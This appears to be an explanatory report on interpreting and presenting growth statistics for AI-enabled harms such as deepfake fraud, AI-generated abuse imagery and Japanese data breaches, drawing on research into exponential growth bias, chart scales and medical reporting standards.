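### Doubling time

Growth is exponential if a count rises by the same percentage in every period of equal length. The doubling time, d, is a convenient measure of its speed. For a count that goes from x₀ to x₁ in a period of length T,

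d = T × ln 2 / ln(x₁ / x₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the growth stays steady, the count after a further time t is x₁ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose that in January 2027 a new AI scam has 50 victims a month, and that this number doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. An older kind of fraud has 5,000 victims a month and grows by 10% a year. The two are equal after t years if

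50 × 4^t = 5,000 × 1.1^t

The solution is t = ln 100 / ln(4 / 1.1), or 3.57 years, so the new scam overtakes the older fraud in late July 2030.

| Date | New scam, victims a month | Older fraud, victims a month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 50 | 5,000 |
| January 2028 | 200 | 5,500 |
| January 2029 | 800 | 6,050 |
| January 2030 | 3,200 | 6,655 |
| Late July 2030 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| January 2031 | 12,800 | 7,321 |

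After two years, the older fraud still has more than seven times as many victims, so a bank that looked only at the counts would have little reason to prepare for the new one.

An error in the first count matters much less here than an error in the growth rate. If the scam really had 100 victims a month at the start, it would overtake the older fraud in January 2030, about six months earlier. But if it doubled every 12 months instead of every six, it wouldn't overtake it until September 2034.

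The doubling time is also less sensitive to a small baseline than the percentage increase is. The IWF's videos doubled every 45 days on average between 2024 and 2025. If the analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the percentage increase would have halved, but the doubling time would have risen only to 52 days.

A doubling time calculated from a small baseline can still be very uncertain. The AI Incident Database's entries on chatbots and self-harm rose from 2 to 12, which gives a doubling time of between four and five months. But the 95% interval for that rise runs from 1.34-fold to 55-fold, so the doubling time could be anywhere from two months to more than two years.

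### How people misjudge compounding

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In an early experiment, published by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975, people continued exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that participants in the 1975 experiment typically answered as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. Something that doubles ten times grows to 1,024 times its original size, but using a fifth of the exponent gives an estimate of only 4 times.

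People misjudge exponential growth less when it is expressed in numbers that fall. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of participants continued decreasing series of numbers correctly, and the bias was considerably weaker than with increasing series. Entrust reports a statistic of this type, the average time between deepfakes, which shrinks as deepfakes become more common. It was five minutes in the company's 2024 report and three minutes in its latest.

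In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) called a seminal early study in this field "seriously flawed". However, researchers found the same bias again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

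In the second study, half the participants first read that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses showed less bias, and they were more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.019). In the third, everyone learned the current count and the doubling time, then forecast the count 15 days ahead. Half worked up to the answer in three-day steps. Their forecasts were 2.7 times as high as the others', and they too were more supportive of distancing (p = 0.024). The evidence for a change in attitudes is weaker than for a change in forecasts. The third study suggests that knowing the doubling time isn't enough by itself, since the people with the lower forecasts knew it too.

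In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) compared ways of describing the same epidemic. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, that a country had 974 cases. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and that precautions would cut this to 9%. Others read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. The students answered without calculators.

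| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without precautions | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases without precautions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Of the students given growth rates, 90% underestimated the number of cases after 30 days, compared with 67% of those given doubling times. Questions about time were much easier, although many individual answers were still wrong. In the growth-rate group, 42% thought it would take more than 30 days to reach a million cases.

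If people think about AI scams in the same way, many who hear that there are 50 victims a month will be unprepared for 7,000, even if they also know the growth rate. But Schonger and Sele told the students how fast the epidemic would grow for the whole period, so their experiment tested only intuitive arithmetic. It didn't test whether people can judge how long growth will last, which is usually the harder problem with AI harms.

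### Why early growth slows

At its 2025 growth rate, the IWF's count would reach about 912,000 videos in 2026 and more than 240 million in 2027. But growth had slowed by the second half of 2025, when the count was doubling about every eight months, measured from one half-year to the next. At that pace, the analysts would find about 9,700 videos in 2026.

A new tool often causes a jump that can't happen again at the same scale. The first AI videos that the IWF saw, in early 2024, were adult pornography with a child's face added, and the first fully synthetic one was choppy and low quality. Many websites can now make such a video from a single picture of a child. Most of the technical difficulty is now gone, so removing it can't cause another jump. New detection methods can cause a similar jump, because the first thorough search of old data finds years of material at once.

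The simplest model of growth that slows is logistic growth:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the current count, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. For a scam, the ceiling might depend on how many criminals are willing to run it or how many people they can reach. While N is a small fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, growth slows to a stop. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic models may suit long-run questions better for this reason.

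The next table shows the new scam under three possible ceilings. In each case, the scam starts with 50 victims a month, and that number initially doubles about every six months.

| Years after the start | Ceiling of 5,000 | Ceiling of 50,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 199 | 200 |
| 2 | 696 | 788 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,963 | 3,010 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 3,606 | 10,199 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 4,559 | 25,309 | 51,200 |

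After one year the three counts differ by at most six, while chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by about 14, so nobody could tell from these data which ceiling applies. Yet with a ceiling of 5,000 the scam never overtakes the older fraud, whereas with 50,000 it does so in early September 2030, only six weeks later than with no ceiling. To estimate the ceiling early, an analyst needs other information, such as how many people use the payment system that the scam exploits.

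The limit on a harm can also change. The IWF's count of AI stills fell in 2025 and then rose steeply in the first half of 2026, so a flat or falling year doesn't prove that a harm has reached its limit.

Even a slight departure from exponential growth can make an exponential forecast badly wrong. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated outbreaks in which the number of new cases was proportional to C^p, where C is the total so far and growth is exponential if p is 1. They set p to 0.96, fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days and found that its forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks. With their settings, a total that starts at one case on day 0 reaches about 217 on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve through the totals for days 0 and 15 gives 47,000 for day 30.

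Real epidemics often depart further from exponential growth than that. Chowell and Viboud report values of p above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco, but an average of about 0.6 for Ebola in West African districts and about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan. Infections at least have a clear reason to grow exponentially, since each patient can infect others. A deepfake scam doesn't directly cause more scams, though criminals do copy each other and share tools.

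### The deepfake shift of March 2022

Abraham and colleagues found a possible early warning in the AI Incident Database's deepfake incidents. They removed the variation they could attribute to media interest and to the availability of deepfake tools, then ran an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level of a series changes. It found an upward shift in March 2022, although the raw counts remained near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023. The adjusted level stayed higher for all 43 months until the data ended in September 2025, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean.

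If the date is right, the risk rose about a year before the increase was obvious from the counts. But the algorithm used data up to 2025. An analyst in April 2022 would have seen only one month of higher risk and couldn't have known that 42 more would follow, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have warned of the increase a year early.

The date also depends on using GitHub stars to measure exposure. The adjusted risk rises when deepfake incidents increase, but it also rises when people give fewer stars to the eight chosen projects.

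Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have come out in 2023. If so, they can't have caused the shift, though they could help explain the surge in the raw counts.

### Japan's breach reports

A recent example from Japan has a much larger baseline. Businesses there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. In October 2026 the regulator published its first preliminary figures on leaks caused by unauthorised access, meaning someone broke into a computer system. The table uses the monthly counts in the regulator's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

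| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the rate from April to June. Those three months had more than 500 reports, so a few missed cases would barely change the multiple. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the 2,094 reports since April already exceeded the 1,256 for the entire previous fiscal year.

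Spring 2026 may have been unusually quiet. *Cybersecurity 2025* (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2025) lists 1,087 reports of unauthorised access for one quarter of fiscal 2024, or about 362 a month. The regulator may have counted these differently, since its new table leaves out sectors such as finance and telecoms that report through other ministries. Still, the October pace was more than four times that monthly figure.

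It's less clear how many separate attacks the 830 reports represent. A company and its contractor may both report the same leak, and an attack on a shared service can affect thousands of companies. The Personal Information Protection Commission's summary of its fiscal 2024 report attributes 2,745 reports to one attack on MKSystem, a firm that runs personnel software. That attack also distorted the figures for leaks of My Number, Japan's national identification number, which rose more than 500%, from 334 to 2,052 (The Japan Times, 2025). Daily Excelsior's *Personal info leak reaches record high in Japan* attributes 1,726 of those leaks to MKSystem, which leaves 326, slightly fewer than the year before.

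The same thing could happen in the regulator's figures for November. On 13 November, attackers breached a service run by the company Plaid, and data leaked from about 2,200 of its business customers, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If half of those customers filed a report, this one attack would add more reports than were filed in the first 16 days of October.

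Companies may also have looked harder for break-ins after the National Cybersecurity Office asked businesses on 9 October to inspect their access logs (Hayashi, 2026, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起 「いつ攻撃受けてもおかしくない」*). Some of the October reports could concern older break-ins. Extra checking can't explain the whole rise, because reports were already increasing in the summer and the office was responding to leaks that had already come to light.

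Nobody has published a count of how many of these attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* reports that "many" are thought to have done so, but the regulator's table has no column for AI. The National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to find targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). That is an expert judgement about the method, and it doesn't show how many of the 830 reports involved AI. The figures are good evidence that leaks from hacking rose sharply in Japan, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

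### Tests for a warning

Five tests help to tell whether fast growth is likely to continue and deserves a response. The growth should last several periods, which makes it harder to explain by luck or a single event. The counting method should stay the same. A known mechanism should be able to keep producing more harm. A second source, with different weaknesses, should show a similar trend. The harm should also be severe enough to justify acting before the results of the other four tests are certain.

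| Test | AI abuse videos found by the IWF | Hacking leaks reported in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Several periods | Yes, up in every half-year from early 2024 to late 2025 | Yes, up every month from June |
| Stable counting | Mostly, though analysts were still learning to recognise the videos | Doubtful, because one attack can produce many reports |
| Known mechanism | Yes, websites that need only one picture | Plausible, AI tools that search for weak points |
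| Second source | Partly, a helpline reported a doubling in callers who used AI for abuse images | Partly, a private survey found a surge in leaks through outsourced services |
| Severity | Very high | High, with about 260 million personal records leaked since April |

The private survey by MM Research Institute found fewer than 10 leaks a month at companies providing cloud services to businesses until the summer, and 52 in November. This is evidence that the increase in the regulator's figures was real, but not that it was ninefold.

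Epidemiologists used second sources in a similar way in 2020. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) compared Italy's confirmed cases with its hospital and intensive-care figures, which depend less on how many people get tested. All three grew at similar rates. They estimated that European cases had doubled about every three days before restrictions, whereas early research from China had suggested six or seven. Over 30 days, cases grow 32-fold if they double every six days and 1,024-fold if they double every three.

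They also found that confirmed cases in Britain kept growing for about nine days after the first national measure, and rose about eightfold in that time. AI harms grow more slowly, but governments also take longer to respond to them. If the new scam doubles every six months and officials need 18 months to gather evidence and act, it too will have grown eightfold. By then it will have had about 3,000 victims, compared with 900 if it had stayed at 50 a month. A rule against publishing growth rates from small baselines could lengthen the delay.

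Some harms are also hard to reverse. Abraham and colleagues point out that people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could respond, and no regulator can recall software from anonymous users.

An early response can be modest. A precaution that takes little money or effort can be worthwhile even if the warning is probably false, while an expensive or intrusive one needs better evidence. According to Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026), Japan's government promised a package of emergency measures on 30 October, although it had no count of AI-assisted attacks. It advised the public to use a different password for each account, turn on multi-factor authentication and be wary of suspicious messages. Those precautions take little effort and help whether or not the attackers used AI.

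## Which reporting formats help people set priorities

People who control a budget usually have to choose among several harms, and the way figures are presented can change their choice. Fahey and colleagues surveyed 182 health authority members in England and found that relative figures made them more willing to fund both breast screening and heart rehabilitation. The effect was larger for screening, where the outcome is rarer. AI misuse that has only just begun is very rare, so relative figures could distort its ranking even more.

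Officials also respond weakly to scale when the figures are absolute. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would spend on each of six invented programmes. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one. The elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, where 1 would be proportional, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly (10^0.33 = 2.1). The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

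Two simple changes made the officials' valuations more sensitive to impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, enough that officials would value a programme with ten times the impact almost four times as much. Converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20, although this added no new information. The programmes were hypothetical and nobody had to rank harms, but the results suggest putting competing harms in one table, in the same units, instead of in separate press releases.

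### Seven formats compared

No trial has compared all seven formats in this table. An asterisk marks verdicts with some experimental support, though none of the experiments involved AI harms. The other verdicts are based only on reasoning.

| Format | Recovers the size | Ranks harms correctly | Shows uncertainty | Warns early | Feasible today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage alone | No* | Poorly* | No | Yes, with many false alarms | Yes |
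| Multiple alone | No | Poorly | No | Yes, with many false alarms | Yes |
| Both counts | Yes | Fairly well, if cases are similar in severity | Partly, since small counts are visible | Partly | Usually |
| Both counts and share of the wider total | Yes | Somewhat better, but shares can mislead* | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
| Harm per exposure | Only for one person or use* | Only with total exposure | Only with an interval | Poorly | Rarely for misuse |
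| Time series on a logarithmic scale, with intervals | Poorly* | Unclear | Yes | Well* | Where monthly or quarterly counts exist |
| Trajectory label with stated confidence | No* | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Rarely for misuse |

A percentage and a multiple contain the same information, and neither includes the baseline. A long percentage can also look more exact than it is. Brown and de Barra (2023) discuss "spurious precision", where a different number would have been equally justifiable, in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*. The IWF's 26,385% comes close to this because it depends heavily on a baseline of 13.

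Printing both counts takes almost no extra work, because a publisher already needs them to calculate the growth rate. Readers can then see when the baseline is tiny. But the counts don't measure severity, so a reader who ranks harms by count gives a $100 theft the same weight as a $25 million theft.

A share adds useful context but can cause a different mistake. In an experiment reported in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997), people were less willing to pay for medical insurance when a disease had more incurable patients, even though the number who could be cured was the same. They seem to have responded to the proportion cured. Similarly, a plan that stops 1,000 of 2,000 deepfake scams may look better than one that stops 1,000 of 50,000 ordinary scams, though both prevent the same harm if the losses per scam are equal.

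Harm per exposure suits someone who wants to know their own risk, but its wording matters. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, advise writers to name the group and the period, use the same denominator, and avoid "1 in x", which is harder to understand when x changes and makes risks seem higher. Pindrop's fraud rate, which went from 1 in 756 calls to 1 in 599, would be clearer as a rise from 13 to 17 in every 10,000 calls.

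Trajectory labels such as "escalating" reduce a lot of analysis to one word, and people may read too much into that word. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports that people who saw risks described only in words gave higher and less accurate estimates of them than people who saw words and numbers. The gap was larger for low probabilities. The experiment tested words for likelihood, so it is indirect evidence about words for trends, but it is a good reason to print the estimates beside the label.

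### How charts and wording change the impression

A chart can show only the people affected, such as 10 coloured figures, or it can also show those unaffected, such as 90 white figures beside them. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that differences look larger when a chart leaves out the unaffected people. People also had stronger intentions to act after seeing these charts. Neither kind of chart is neutral, because the choice between them changes how large the same difference looks.

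Charts of AI incidents usually have one bar per year. Stanford's figures for the AI Incident Database show 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A chart of these figures leaves out the uses of AI that caused no incident, so the rise probably looks larger than it would if they were included. But the experiments used risks with known denominators, and nobody knows the right denominator for AI incidents. A bar for all uses of AI would also be so tall that the incidents, including those in which people died, would be too small to see.

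Some harms can be shown as part of a more sensible total. The IWF could draw its 3,443 AI videos as the coloured part of a bar for all 63,682 criminal videos it assessed in 2025. For the incident database, it would be better to keep the yearly bars and add what is known about their reliability. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval is about 203 to 263 for 2024 and about 325 to 399 for 2025. A lighter section of each bar could show incidents that editors added after the total was first published, and a note could mark any change in how they search.

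Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less when a rise is given as an increase ("3 more in 100, on top of 10 in 100") than as two levels ("13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100"). This rests on two findings, both about side effects. The choice hardly matters for harms with tiny baselines, because the increase is almost as large as the new total, as in "13 videos, then 3,430 more" and "13 videos, then 3,443". It could matter for investment fraud, where "another 25,000 complaints" may sound milder than "48,000 complaints, then 73,000". Trevena and colleagues recommend giving both levels and, if possible, the difference, which leaves writers less room to choose the wording that suits them.

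Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding a part-to-whole chart to a pair of probabilities doesn't change how large the difference between them seems, so a publisher without a graphics department needn't worry much about leaving the chart out.

### Logarithmic charts

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line. The IWF's half-yearly counts of AI videos were 2, 11, 1,286 and 2,157. On a linear chart, the last rise is about two thirds as tall as the one before it. On a logarithmic chart, it is about a ninth as tall, which makes the slowdown in growth obvious but hides the 871 additional videos. A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so it can't show the year before a new harm first appeared, when the count was zero.

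Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested both scales on 95 students with invented COVID-19 data for three countries.

| Task | Correct with linear scale | Correct with logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
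| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Students described the data better with the linear scale, but they recognised where a curve was heading better with the logarithmic scale. When forecasting a number, they guessed too low with the linear scale and too high with the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both scales. The curves were smooth, unlike monthly counts of a new AI harm, which are usually noisy.

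A larger experiment also found that people read linear graphs more accurately than logarithmic ones. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of US COVID-19 deaths on one of the two scales and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84% answered correctly with the linear scale and 41% with the logarithmic one.

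Romano and colleagues also concluded that the scale changes policy preferences, but the evidence is weak. In the simplest comparison, the two groups barely differed in their support for closing businesses (p = 0.62), and the difference in worry about the health crisis could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Clearer differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the graphs. Since the graphs affected that understanding, the adjustment could have created the differences. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, a study of 2,500 Canadians, found that the scale did not affect support for confinement.

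A sensible compromise is to give trained analysts logarithmic charts with intervals and everyone else linear charts with numbers on the bars. The public may also trust linear scales slightly more, since *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reported a small difference in their favor.

### Reporting rules from medicine

Medical journals ask researchers to follow a checklist called CONSORT when they report a trial. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the current version requires both the absolute and the relative effect, with confidence intervals. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* illustrates this with a table from a trial with premature babies. Of the babies who received early treatment, 31.9% died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of birth, compared with 38.2% of those who received delayed, selective treatment. The table gives these percentages, the numbers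 of babies behind them, the risk ratio (0.84, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) and the difference (6.3 percentage points, confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9).

The guidance argues that neither measure is complete alone, partly because an absolute difference depends on the baseline risk, which makes it harder to apply to other groups. That argument is weaker for AI misuse, because relative changes aren't stable there either. In one year, the IWF's growth rates ranged from −34% for AI stills to 26,385% for AI videos.

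CONSORT's advice on reporting side effects is also useful for AI harms. It calls for researchers to report the harms they checked for systematically, even if they found none, and to state whether they counted people or events. It strongly discourages using thresholds to decide which harms to report. A monitor of AI misuse could publish its full list of categories every year, including those with no cases, so that readers see the fastest-growing category alongside the others.

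Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trial reports followed the advice to give both absolute and relative effects. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests either stronger encouragement from journals or a looser rule, since the rates in both groups plus one measure of the effect can arguably convey the full picture. For AI harms, the looser rule would mean reporting two counts or rates and one comparison.

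Under the British drug industry's own marketing code, quoted in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, companies should never mention a relative risk without the absolute risk, although they may give the absolute risk alone. Security companies could adopt the same rule for growth rates and always report them with the underlying counts. Those that want to keep their counts private could publish rates per 10,000 checks instead.

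Medicine also has a standard way to show how reliable each figure is. Cochrane's reviews put their main results in a "summary of findings" table, which grades the certainty of each as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the grade for problems such as biased studies, wide confidence intervals or evidence from a different kind of patient. Researchers could grade counts of AI harms too, based on who was looking for cases, whether the method stayed the same, and how many cases there were.

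### Three risks and one budget

A hypothetical agency has money to tackle one of three kinds of fraud. In the first, a caller clones a relative's voice and asks for money. In the second, criminals use AI to write convincing invoices that appear to come from real suppliers. In the third, a fake executive in a video meeting orders a transfer.

| | Cloned relatives | Fake invoices | Fake executives |
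|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases last year | 5 | 5,000 | 12 |
| Recorded cases this year | 40 | 5,500 | 24 |
| Growth | 700% | 10% | 100% |
| 95% interval for the multiple | 3.2 to 26 | 1.06 to 1.14 | 0.96 to 4.4 |
| Average loss per case | $3,000 | $4,000 | $600,000 |
| Source | News stories | Compulsory bank reports | Police files |
| Estimated share recorded | 2% | Nearly all | 80% |

By growth, cloned relatives come first, fake executives second and fake invoices third.

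To estimate this year's losses, the agency divides the number of recorded cases by the share of cases that get recorded, then multiplies by the average loss. For cloned relatives, that is 40 / 0.02 × $3,000, or $6 million. The estimates for fake invoices and fake executives are $22 million and $18 million, so invoices now rank first and cloned relatives last.

Next year's losses also depend on how fast each fraud grows. The analysts think much of the eightfold rise in cloned relatives came from growing press interest, so they expect those cases to double. They expect fake executives to grow by half, because the interval for the recorded doubling includes no change, and invoice fraud to grow by another 10%. The expected losses are then $27 million for fake executives, $24 million for fake invoices and $12 million for cloned relatives. This ranking puts fake executives first, so each of the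 three rankings has a different fraud at the top.

The example needs two more facts to show every format. Recorded frauds of all kinds total 50,000 this year, and businesses paid 10 million invoices last year and 12.5 million this year. Nobody knows how many attempts the other two frauds involved. The last column shows the predicted choice of a reader who sees only that format.

| Format | Cloned relatives | Fake invoices | Fake executives | Likely choice |
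|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage alone | 700% | 10% | 100% | Cloned relatives |
| Multiple alone | 8 | 1.1 | 2 | Cloned relatives |
| Both counts | 5, then 40 | 5,000, then 5,500 | 12, then 24 | Fake invoices |
| Both counts and share of all fraud | 5, then 40 (0.08%) | 5,000, then 5,500 (11%) | 12, then 24 (0.05%) | Fake invoices |
| Harm per 10,000 invoices or attempts | Unknown | 5, then 4.4 | Unknown | Unclear |
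| Logarithmic chart with intervals | Steep line, wide interval | High, almost flat line | Rising line, wide interval | Cloned relatives or fake invoices |
| Trajectory label | Unclassifiable | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Unclear |

None of the seven formats would be likely to lead a reader to prioritize fake-executive fraud, which has the highest expected losses, because none includes the loss per case. The numbers in this example were invented to make the rankings differ, so they don't measure how often formats mislead in practice. But the example shows that presenting growth better can't make up for leaving out severity.

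A summary table in the medical style would include it.

| Fraud | Losses this year | Expected losses next year | Plausible range | Certainty | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake executives | $18m | $27m | $12m to $54m | Low | Few cases, and a few large thefts decide the total |
| Fake invoices | $22m | $24m | $23m to $25m | High | Nearly complete reports, steady growth |
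| Cloned relatives | $6m | $12m | $2m to $48m | Very low | Most cases never reach the news |

The low end of each range combines the lowest plausible values for that fraud, and the high end combines the highest. For cloned-relative fraud, for example, the news might cover 1% to 5% of cases, and growth might range from none to fourfold.

The table shows that losses from fake-executive and fake-invoice scams are nearly tied, while cloned-relative scams could cause the largest or smallest losses of the three. The agency might choose invoices because the estimate is firm, or fake executives because the possible losses are larger. It could also first review a sample of bank fraud claims for mentions of a familiar voice, which would narrow the wide range for cloned-relative scams at little cost. The final choice depends on how much loss each dollar would prevent, which can't be determined from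 incident counts.

### A template, and two headlines rewritten

A short report of a rise could follow this pattern, with the words in italics filled in:

> *Source* recorded *count* cases of *harm* in *period*, compared with *count* in *an earlier period of the same length*. The later count is *share or rate* of *wider total*. A typical case involves *loss or injury*. The figures cover *the people or events included in the source's data*, and *main other reason* may also have changed the count. The certainty of these figures is *grade*.

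If a figure doesn't exist, the writer should put "unknown" instead of dropping the line. A growth rate can follow the counts if the baseline is large enough to support one.

Quinn's headline about Signicat's data was "Deepfake Fraud Explodes 2,000% In Three Years". A version based on the template would be "Deepfakes made up 6.5% of fraud attempts detected by one identity company". The story could then continue:

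> Signicat reported a share of 0.1% three years earlier. It did not publish the number of attempts or the losses. The figures cover its own customers and include failed attempts. Certainty is low because the two shares don't match the company's growth figure.

Pandey's headline about the IWF was "AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%", which compared six months with twelve. It could become "Analysts found 6,310 AI images of child abuse in six months, after 4,512 in all of 2025". The text would add:

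> The monthly average rose from 376 to 1,052. The count covers still images that people reported or analysts found, and one child may appear in many of them. It is highly certain that the hotline found far more images, but less certain that the number in circulation rose as fast.

The first rewrite makes the threat sound smaller and the second makes it sound larger, so the template doesn't simply tone down bad news.

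### Sensational counts, attention and missing denominators

Absolute numbers can be sensational too, as when people misread the generative-AI tag on a million US reports of abuse images. Brown and de Barra give a milder example, a British health service page that says breast screening saves about 1,300 lives a year. A woman can learn little from that figure about her own chance of benefiting unless she also knows how many women are screened. But Brown and de Barra accept that raw numbers can be reasonable for policymakers comparing programmes. The same applies to a minister comparing frauds, provided the counts come with their source and the wider total.

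Campaigners may reply that careful figures don't get attention, and that without attention nobody funds anything. The BBC experiment by Farmer and colleagues is only partial evidence against this. Readers found the absolute version just as interesting, but they had already clicked on a headline with no risk figure in it and read to the end. A dramatic percentage in the headline might still attract more clicks.

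Public attention is limited. If every campaign leads with its largest percentage, harms that started from small baselines will usually get more attention than serious harms with large baselines, such as ordinary investment fraud. News coverage is already poorly matched to harm. Farmer and colleagues cite an analysis of the press in which tobacco got 23% of the space that its share of deaths would justify, and illegal drugs got 1,740%. Per death, drugs got about 76 times as much space as tobacco.

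Brown and de Barra would classify some of these methods as potentially "non-honest", including relative figures without absolute ones and claims of "up to" some maximum. They leave open whether a good cause can justify using them. Campaigners can often make a stronger case without them. The IWF, for example, can lead with the fact that 65% of the AI videos it found were in the most serious legal category.

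Missing denominators are the hardest problem, because nobody counts failed scams. A writer can still give both counts, their source, and the share of a known total, and mark the number of attempts as unknown. Agencies that run official reporting systems can fill some of the gaps by adding a question to their forms. The FBI's new section on AI gives next year's readers a baseline, and Japan's regulator could provide one by adding a column for AI to its table of breaches.
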